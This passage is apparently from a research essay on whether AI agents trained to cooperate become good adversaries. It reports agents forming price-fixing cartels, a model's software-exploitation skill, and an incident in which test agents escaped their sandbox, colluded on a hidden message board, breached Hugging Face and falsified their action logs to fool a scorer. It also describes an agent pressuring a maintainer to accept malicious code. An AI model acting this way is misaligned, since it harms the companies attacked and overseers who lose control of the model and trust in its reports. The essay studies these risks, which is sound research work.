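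Willingness to scheme has not closely tracked success, however. Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing in its five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it came last. GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude, beat both. (In other simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.) Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said GPT-5.5 had used clean tactics to beat Opus 4.7 in an earlier contest. Altman was praising his own company's model, but the result makes sense, because a cartel keeps prices high and an agent outside it can sell for less.

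### An unplanned experiment with training

The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 comes closest to showing what adversarial training contributes. Opus 4.7's training included a component on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic dropped this component for Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 deceives people and goes along with misuse substantially less often than Opus 4.7. But Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and paid honest suppliers about twice as much.

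These losses are better evidence of inability than Claudius's discounts were. Neither honesty nor a wish to please customers would lead an agent to send $9,000 to a fraudster. If the missing training caused the losses, resisting exploitation depended partly on experience with opponents, and using a newer model did not make up for the lack of that experience. The same training may have taught Opus 4.7 both to cheat and to avoid being cheated.

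But the component also covered ordinary business skills, and Opus 4.8 got worse at tasks that involve no opponent. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it did poorly on a separate test, Blueprint-Bench 2. At the highest reasoning setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. At a lower setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. It may therefore have lost some of the money to fraudsters because it forgot or ignored what it had already decided, as Claudius did after agreeing to change its discount policy.

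Opus 5's record balance could settle part of this question. It would be evidence for general capability if Anthropic trained the model without that component, and for experience with adversaries if Anthropic restored it.

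## From writing software to attacking networks

Uncertainty about what a model practised in training also affects the most striking claim of carry-over so far. Developers train language models at length in the approved work of writing and repairing software, and the same models have become good at breaking into it. The two skills are plausibly related, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it and working out how the program goes wrong.

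### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at attacking software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's system card reports a large improvement over the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks, so the improvement was broad.

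In the main test, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported flaw was real and worth attention. The instruction had the model look for ways to make a thing fail, a habit that Schneier's engineers lacked. One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

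Nobody had known about these flaws, so the model could not have memorised them from its training data. Its training could still have included the same kind of search for other flaws.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on two tests of exploitation, in which a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks built from known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
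| Crashes of the two mildest grades, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control of the program, in the same test | 0 | 10 |

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So skill at exploiting flaws lagged behind skill at repairing them, as the second answer predicts, but it closed much of the gap within one generation of models.

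General progress could have produced a jump this large without any special training by Anthropic, because gains in reliability compound over the steps of an attack. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 75 percent of the time will succeed in 0.3 percent of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in 36 percent. Improving the reliability of each step by about a quarter makes the whole attack more than a hundred times as likely to work. This arithmetic doesn't show that general progress actually caused the jump.

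The word "explicitly" limits what Carlini and colleagues claim. Their statement rules out training meant to produce these abilities, but the training could still have included repairing security flaws, and a model that repairs a flaw will often trigger it first to check that the repair works. Training data drawn from much of the public internet also includes many accounts of past attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. In the earlier notation, Mythos Preview's *g* was clearly high, but nobody outside Anthropic can assume that its *k* was zero.

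Ordinary programming tasks may provide adversarial practice by accident. The blogger uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, suggests that the model's skill came from this. Reinforcement learning on code rewards a model for passing automatic checks. When the checks have gaps, a model that finds a gap gets the same reward as one that does the work, so training teaches it to look for gaps. This is only a commentator's guess about Anthropic, but the mechanism resembles the example of the program that learned to make slanted news look balanced.

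There is better evidence that something similar happened at OpenAI. Its technical report of August 2026 describes a training run in May in which an agent was given a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. After trying for a long time, the agent tried to break into an internal server to get to the internet. Other agents in training that month left one another notes on the same server, and by 26 May some had got online. A harmless spreadsheet task had led the first agent to practise getting past a barrier.

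### A network with nobody defending it

Finding a flaw in one program is a small part of attacking an organisation. An attacker usually has to move through many machines, use what it learns on one to enter the next, and keep track of it all for hours or days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to measure how well models can do this. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

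According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Average progress rose by a bit more than a third, while complete successes rose from none to three, which is about what one would expect from the arithmetic about chains of steps.

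AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference as large as that between 3 and 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had done so before.

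These results support the idea that planning and technical skill carry over from writing software to attacking networks. The model had to choose a route, recover from dead ends and combine facts it had learned hours apart, as a programmer must when tracing a fault through a large system. The two kinds of skill have also grown at similar rates. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software tasks, figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. But companies may simply be improving both at once, as with the games in Game Arena, and security tasks are largely software work anyway.

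The simulated networks are fixed defences, like the frozen copy of KataGo. AISI points out that they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that each of the 32 steps carries, to take an invented figure, a 5 percent chance that a defender notices and shuts the attack down. An attacker that made no mistakes would get through unnoticed only 19 percent of the time. A model that completes the undefended network in 6 of 10 attempts would complete this one in about 12 percent of attempts, or fewer if each failed try at a step gave the defender another chance to notice. A model that knew about the alarms might work more quietly,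 which would be a form of concealment, but the test gives a model no reason to attempt it.

A defender who spots an intruder can close the route it used, watch for its return or plant false information, and the intruder then needs another plan. In May, AISI said it was developing new networks with active defences.

### Seven hundred agents and a real company

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that did have defenders. It runs a website where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its own agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require exploiting a particular flaw in a program. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

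Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found a message board that other agents had set up without permission. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

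OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of a single machine to having administrative access in several of the company's clusters. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to pass.

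None of this shows what a model trained only on approved, cooperative work could do. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training took place while agents were using the earlier message board and had internet access that OpenAI did not intend, so the model had already had some practice at this sort of thing.

The training in teamwork probably helped. Agents shared discoveries, took assignments from coordinators and developed rules for staying out of one another's way, though these sometimes broke down into conflict. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. Cooperative competence therefore contributed to an attack, but this is a weaker kind of carry-over than a common core requires, because the agents used their skill at cooperation to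 cooperate with one another, as soldiers in an army do.

It was also an easy kind of cooperation. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to contain enough information, perhaps because the sender and reader were the same model or similar ones. Carroll and colleagues' self-play programs had the same advantage when they played with copies of themselves.

The agents were much worse at working out what they faced. Within hours, they had a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine the record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort. By 13 July, they still had no general way to beat the scoring. GPT-5.4 had similar trouble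 understanding its opponent in the hide-and-seek game.

The imaginary check did lead the agents to practise concealment. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small trials, though they note that more extensive ones would have been harder to detect. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which stated their plans plainly, so they had learned only part of concealment.

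Because the agents shared information, each could also draw on the others' experience. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. An agent that arrived on the third day could read what hundreds of others had already tried. In the earlier notation, its own *k* was zero, but it could draw on the *k* of the whole group. A group can also keep learning after opponents switch off some of its members.

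### What happened when people responded

The attack lasted for days, but the defenders were active for only a small part of it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 4 July | Controlled an internal OpenAI server and exchanged messages through it | OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the test continue |
| 5 to 7 July | | OpenAI took the server offline, closed the routes it had found and restarted its tests with a new server |
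| 8 to 10 July | New agents set up another message board, reached the internet and found login details for Hugging Face | |
| 11 and 12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | |
| 13 July | The few remaining agents lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 19 and 20 July | Agents in other test runs took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI noticed, stopped the tests and linked its agents to Hugging Face |

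Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Hugging Face was slow to respond because 11 and 12 July were a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it detected the intrusion early the following week, and that it has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day. Hugging Face's defences were therefore almost fixed during the hours when the agents did most of the damage, though they still posed real obstacles. Fortune (2026) reports, from Hugging Face's later technical account, that most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed and that they quickly replaced a failed approach with another. That persistence is impressive, but it is enough only while the defenders are not changing their defences in response.

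Few agents were still running when Hugging Face responded. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports the same decline in daily actions, from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

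Wijk and colleagues quote three of the agents that were shut out. One noticed that its login had expired, considered getting a new one, and decided to wait. Another guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and also waited. The third posted on the message board that its login no longer worked and that this line of attack was no longer viable. None of the three seems to have considered that somebody had discovered them. This looks like a failure of counter-adaptation, but three quotations are a small sample, and they come from an analysis that relied heavily on AI agents that Wijk and colleagues describe as often unreliable. Also, the agents most likely to have organised a second attempt had already stopped running.

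OpenAI's earlier response was a slightly better test. The company closed the routes it knew about on 5 and 6 July and restarted with an empty server. By 8 July its agents had found other routes, so as a group they had adapted to a countermeasure within days. But the agents that found them belonged to new runs that began after OpenAI had changed the barrier, so they faced a fixed defence. They also had little reason to fear being watched, because the people in charge of OpenAI's response had not realised that agents were communicating with one another.

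OpenAI's next response left the agents no chance to adapt. The company stopped the tests on 20 July, shut down the whole family of internal models within days, and on 25 July ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. A defender who owns the machines an attacker runs on can shut it down without outwitting it, provided the defender notices it in time.

Defenders can also draw on the same general abilities. Hugging Face's monitoring used language models to pick out the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then used another language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can run on their own computers. Better general skill therefore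 helps attackers more against older defences than against defenders who have the same models. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, though they think attackers may have the advantage for a while.

### A maintainer who said no

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent needed the approval of the project's maintainer and pressured them to accept the code, but the maintainer rejected it.

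At Hugging Face, the agents mostly dealt with machines, which processed any correctly formatted input. They did less well when they needed a person's approval. They asked for access to private datasets and got it in a few cases, but received no reply in others. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. OpenAI says that a change its agents proposed to the project on 13 July was never incorporated.

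Breaking into a server is like locking the box in Sodian and Frith's experiment, and getting code past a maintainer is like lying to the thief. But the maintainer is harder to deceive, because a maintainer can read the code, ask what it is for and become more suspicious with every answer. Pressuring the maintainer may even have made things worse for the agent, since honest contributors seldom have much reason to do so. Agents on OpenAI's message board had put heavy pressure on one another to join risky experiments, and a number of them agreed. But those agents were largely copies of one model with the same aim, while the maintainer had no reason to share the agent's aim.

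One refusal doesn't show how often such attempts fail, since the maintainer may have been unusually careful. Even if most attempts fail, an agent that can write to a thousand maintainers needs only one to give in. It would be more informative to know what an agent does after the first refusal, and whether its second attempt is better suited to the maintainer who refused.

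## What evidence would separate the two answers

The maintainer's refusal would be stronger evidence if anyone knew how much practice the agent had already had at persuading reluctant people. Experimenters can control that practice by training some identical copies of an agent with partners and others against opponents, then testing every copy against new opponents. Yuan and colleagues came close to this with their tic-tac-toe, poker and Hanabi models, but their test opponents never adapted.

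### Four kinds of practice

The design needs four groups of agents with different training, much as Emery and Clayton compared jays with different histories. Partner-trained agents practise only with others who share their goal, and opponent-trained agents practise only against others who work against them. Mixed agents divide their time equally between the two. Solitary agents solve puzzles alone. They get as much practice as the rest, because any training may teach a model to follow rules and keep its replies short, and that alone can raise its scores.

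The cooperative and competitive tasks should differ as little as possible. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes a task that comes close to this, because only the goal changes between its two versions. Two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. Only one agent knows which. In the cooperative version, the informed agent has to guide the other to the money, and in the competitive version, to the empty box. The agents move, turn and show facial expressions for ten rounds, and also speak in three of them. At the end, the box closer to the uninformed agent opens.

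Yan and colleagues tested 11 models that handle both images and text, with up to about 14 billion parameters. Most could not even send a consistent signal by moving or looking, and in many pairs the uninformed agent favoured one box whatever its partner did, like the apes that always chose the same side. A hybrid system with a theory-of-mind module succeeded at both guiding and misleading, so one module can serve both purposes. But its designers specified the module by hand, so this does not show that an agent trained only to guide would develop one that also works for misleading.

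After training, all four groups would face an unfamiliar partner, a fixed defence and an opponent that adapts. Each contest with the adapting opponent should last many rounds, with the opponent revising its play throughout, so that even an agent's first contest tests counter-adaptation. The opponents should also differ from those in training, because the opponent-trained agents might otherwise do well only by recognising them. KataGo, for example, was very strong against the kind of play it had trained on but lost to opponents that played differently.

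The predictions below are for the partner-trained agents.

| Test | If general ability suffices | If it gives only a head start | If opposition needs its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defence | Equal the opponent-trained agents | Equal them, or soon catch up | May equal them |
| Adapting opponent, first contest | Equal the opponent-trained agents | Usually lose | Do no better than the solitary agents |
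| Adapting opponent, with practice | Have little left to learn | Catch up quickly | Learn as slowly as the solitary agents |
| The same tests with more capable models | Any remaining gap closes | Catching up takes fewer contests | The gap remains |

Both answers allow a capable agent to beat the fixed defence, so that result alone cannot separate them. The claim that general ability suffices would be seriously weakened if partner-trained agents did well with strangers and against fixed defences but kept losing their first contests with adapting opponents, while opponent-trained agents of the same size won theirs. The pattern would have to persist as the models became more capable. The opposite answer would be refuted if partner-trained agents won those first contests about as often as opponent-trained ones.

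If the solitary agents do as well against opponents as the partner-trained agents, general problem-solving is enough to explain the success, and working with others has added nothing. If practice with partners can replace practice with opponents, the mixed agents, which spend half their training on each, should beat opponents more often than agents given only the opponent half of that training.

### First contests and savings

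To measure a head start, experimenters can count how many contests each agent needs to reach a set win rate. Researchers on transfer call this number the time to threshold. If a fresh agent needed 10,000 contests to start winning half the time and a partner-trained agent needed 2,000, the partner-trained agent would need 80 percent fewer. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a 2020 survey, distinguishes the time to threshold from the jumpstart, which is the improvement in an agent's performance at the beginning of the new task, and from the level the agent finally reaches.

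A large saving does not imply a large jumpstart, or the reverse. The table adds another invented agent to the example.

| Agent | Wins its first contest | Contests needed to win half | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2% | 10,000 | |
| Partner-trained, A | 2% | 2,000 | 80% |
| Partner-trained, B | 30% | 9,000 | 10% |

If operators will switch an agent off after one failed attempt, B is far more dangerous than A, because it succeeds 30 percent of the time and A only 2 percent. If both agents can first practise for 3,000 contests in a simulation that nobody is watching, A is probably the more dangerous, since it will already be winning at least half of its contests. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* similarly recommends the jumpstart for cases in which an agent must perform as well as possible from the moment of deployment. (*An Optimization Framework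 for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) averages over the first few attempts, but an agent with one attempt has nothing to average.)

Jumpstart and time to threshold also give different results in practice. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in which training on one video game gave no jumpstart on another. Even so, with one training mixture the time to threshold fell 27 percent, from 435 rounds of training to 319. With another mixture it rose to 872, so earlier training can also slow later learning.

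How much partner training speeds up learning to compete depends on the win rate that experimenters choose as the threshold. It might help an agent reach 50 percent quickly but not help it reach 95 percent. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar point, that time to threshold can measure either generalisation or mastery, depending on the threshold. Reporting results for several thresholds would be sensible.

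Experimenters also have to decide whether to count the partner training. If it took as long as 20,000 contests, the partner-trained agent in the example needed the equivalent of 22,000 in all and saved nothing. Experimenters should count it when looking for the most efficient way to train a fighter, but not when predicting what an AI system could do to its overseers, because developers will train systems to cooperate anyway.

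An agent can have only one first contest, and the result is only a win or a loss. But a software agent, unlike an animal, can be copied. If 400 copies each play a first contest, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Models that have read about deception

All of this assumes that experimenters know how much adversarial experience an agent has had, but with a language model, they don't. Before it faces its first opponent, it has been trained on text about the Trojan Horse, card sharps, double agents and divorces. This text provides second-hand experience, though not practice in the ordinary sense, and may help the model a lot. A partner-trained language model that wins its first contest could be applying general ability or copying a strategy from that text.

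One test is to remove accounts of deception from the text before training a model on it. Nobody seems to have done this for adversarial skill, but researchers have done it for other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed a little over 8 percent of the documents. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also remained hard to teach, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about those topics. The study was meant to test a safeguard, but the amount of further training a filtered model needs to catch up also measures savings.

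In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training data word by word. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. The word-by-word filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, which borders on medicine, but not of other subjects.

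Studies of grammar have had different results. English has a construction in which "a" comes before a plural, as in "a beautiful five days". *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) describes models that learned this construction after researchers removed every example from the training text. The models did worse when the researchers also removed related constructions, so they had apparently inferred the rule from those. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports similar generalisation for a wide range of constructions, and *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct examples had limited and inconsistent effects.

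One test would be to train a model on text that includes honest mistakes but no lies, then enter it in contests where deception helps. If general ability suffices, the model should deceive well in its first contest, because it may be able to work out how to lie from knowing that people want things, act on what they believe and sometimes believe what is false. If adversarial competence requires its own experience, the model should do badly and learn slowly.

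It is hard to decide which text to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing depending on the context. Lies are harder to identify, because a remark like "I was at home all evening" seems innocent until a witness contradicts it four chapters later. Models can also learn from small amounts of text, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. But a filter that removes every false belief would also remove much of the material for learning theory of mind, and the model might then lie poorly because it understands people poorly. The filter should therefore keep stories about misunderstandings, lost letters and people looking for their keys in the wrong drawer. An equal amount of unrelated text should be removed from the comparison model's training data.

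Training on a restricted library is at least feasible. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on only 54 billion tokens of pre-1913 text, and it still understood language reasonably well. They also had to keep out later knowledge when they taught the model to follow instructions. Researchers training a model without examples of deception would need to take the same care to exclude them at that stage. The pre-1913 text presumably includes many Victorian swindlers but no phishing emails. Researchers could test transfer from one kind of deception to another by describing a modern office network to the 1913 model and seeing whether it comes up with the phishing email by itself.

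O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when the prompt supplied it. A similar test could show whether a model lacks information about deception or practice against opponents. If a filtered model reads a handbook on deception just before a contest and immediately plays as well as an unfiltered one, it lacked only information. If both models still lose to adapting opponents that a model trained against opponents beats, then reading the handbook has not made up for the lack of practice.

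There are good reasons to think that learning about deception from books sometimes won't carry over to real opponents. A narrator usually tells the reader what the victim believes, but a real opponent keeps that to herself. GPT-5.4 had this trouble in hide-and-seek. Books also overrepresent deceptions that somebody exposed or boasted about. And a reader never learns how an opponent would have reacted to her own lie, or what that opponent has noticed about her.

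### Looking inside brains and networks

If one mechanism produces both kinds of competence, researchers may be able to find it. *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network* (Lissek, Peters and colleagues, 2008) reports brain scans of 13 adults looking at six cartoon stories. Two stories showed characters cooperating, two showed one character deceiving another, and two showed a pair cooperating to deceive a third character. The participants thought about what the characters intended and expected. For comparison, they answered questions about colours and objects while looking at the same pictures in jumbled order.

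Cooperation and deception both activated the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, along with parts of the parietal and cingulate cortex. Deception also activated areas of the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. At first sight, this looks like a common core with an extra part for opposition.

The evidence is too weak to settle the question. Lissek and colleagues' participants watched deception rather than practising it, and saw only two stories of each kind. Unlike the cooperative stories, the deceptive ones involved both a false belief and unfair behaviour. A story about an innocent misunderstanding would have helped to separate the two. The study also used a lenient statistical threshold (*p* < 0.02, without correction for the many places tested), and results from small imaging studies do not always hold up. *Neural mechanisms of deception in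 a social context* describes an attempt to replicate a comparison of lies with true statements meant to mislead. The original study had found a difference in the temporoparietal area on both sides of the brain, but the replication found it only on the left. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* pools many studies of deception but leaves the comparison with theory-of-mind areas to future work.

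Shared brain activity would not prove a shared mechanism, even in a large and careful study. The smallest unit in the scans by Lissek and colleagues was a block about 3.5 millimetres across, which holds hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, so cooperation and deception could use different cells in the same block. An area may also be active in both because both involve following a story. Different activity would not prove separate mechanisms either, because a harder task may demand more of the same work. The stories with three characters produced the most widespread activity, and Lissek and colleagues suggest this was because they were more complex.

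Disabling a component and seeing which skills suffer would provide stronger evidence. Researchers can't ethically do lasting damage to a healthy person's brain, but they can easily disable parts of a language model. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for units in language models that respond differently to questions about mental states than to closely matched questions that don't require theory of mind. They then experimented on these units to test whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). They call their evidence for shared machinery suggestive.

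Theory-of-mind and pragmatic reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.68 across 48 models, though the wide range of model sizes (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) probably raised it. More usefully, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than a measure of general language ability did. Repeating this comparison with deception in place of pragmatic reasoning would test for a common core.

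The main danger is disabling something much more basic than theory of mind. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered a tiny set of parameters they had identified as important for theory of mind. In one version of Llama 3, changing no more than 0.003 percent of the parameters reduced the average score on theory-of-mind tasks from 61.7 to 49.0, while random changes had no such effect. But most of the altered models also became worse at repeating a passage accurately and at answering general-knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models track the positions of words, and damage of that kind would also lower scores on false-belief tests. In Jamba, a model that tracks positions differently, they found no set of parameters whose alteration clearly harmed theory of mind.

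A better experiment would use only cooperative tasks to locate the units, disable them, and then test helping, misleading and an unrelated skill such as arithmetic. Suppose success at helping fell from 80 to 50 percent and success at misleading from 70 to 45, while arithmetic stayed the same. This would be good evidence of a shared component. If only helping suffered, the component would be specific to cooperation, and if arithmetic also fell sharply, the component would be more general. The experimenters should also repeat the search with deceptive tasks and, as a control, disable an equal number of randomly chosen units.

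A shared component would still not show that general ability is sufficient. Researchers could examine a model trained to cooperate with partners, before and after it learns to beat opponents. If disabling the units it already used to cooperate also removes the new skill, the model probably built that skill on its existing ability. If the skill survives, the model has learned something separate from competing.

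### Reluctance and general ability

Partner training may make an agent less willing to oppose anyone, as Claudius's discounts suggest. Experimenters should therefore tell every agent that deception is allowed and reward it for winning. A few rounds of training on an easy deception might overcome reluctance more reliably, but they would also give the partner-trained agents the adversarial practice they are supposed to lack. It is probably safest to start with instructions alone, then give all four groups the same few rounds of this training in an unrelated game and see whether the partner-trained agents suddenly improve.

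Results from the filtered models need careful interpretation, because training data can change a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes precise knowledge much better than it removes tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models' behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. A filter for deception could therefore leave a model willing to lie but bad at it, and the model's score would be weak evidence of how willing it is.

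A false statement is not enough to show skill at deceiving, either. Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found that models in guessing and stock-trading games can produce deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism people assume is behind it. Other tests gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. Experimenters can check for this by sometimes letting the opponent see the truth beforehand. An agent that still tells the same lie is not accounting for what its opponent knows.

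Experimenters should test general ability separately, on problems that involve no other agent. If training with partners also improves those scores, they should compare partner-trained agents with solo-trained agents that score equally well. They also need several training runs of each kind, to allow for chance differences between runs. Three model sizes, two text datasets, four kinds of practice and five repetitions would require 120 training runs. Only six would have to begin with expensive training from scratch, because agents of the same size trained on the same text can all start as copies of one model.
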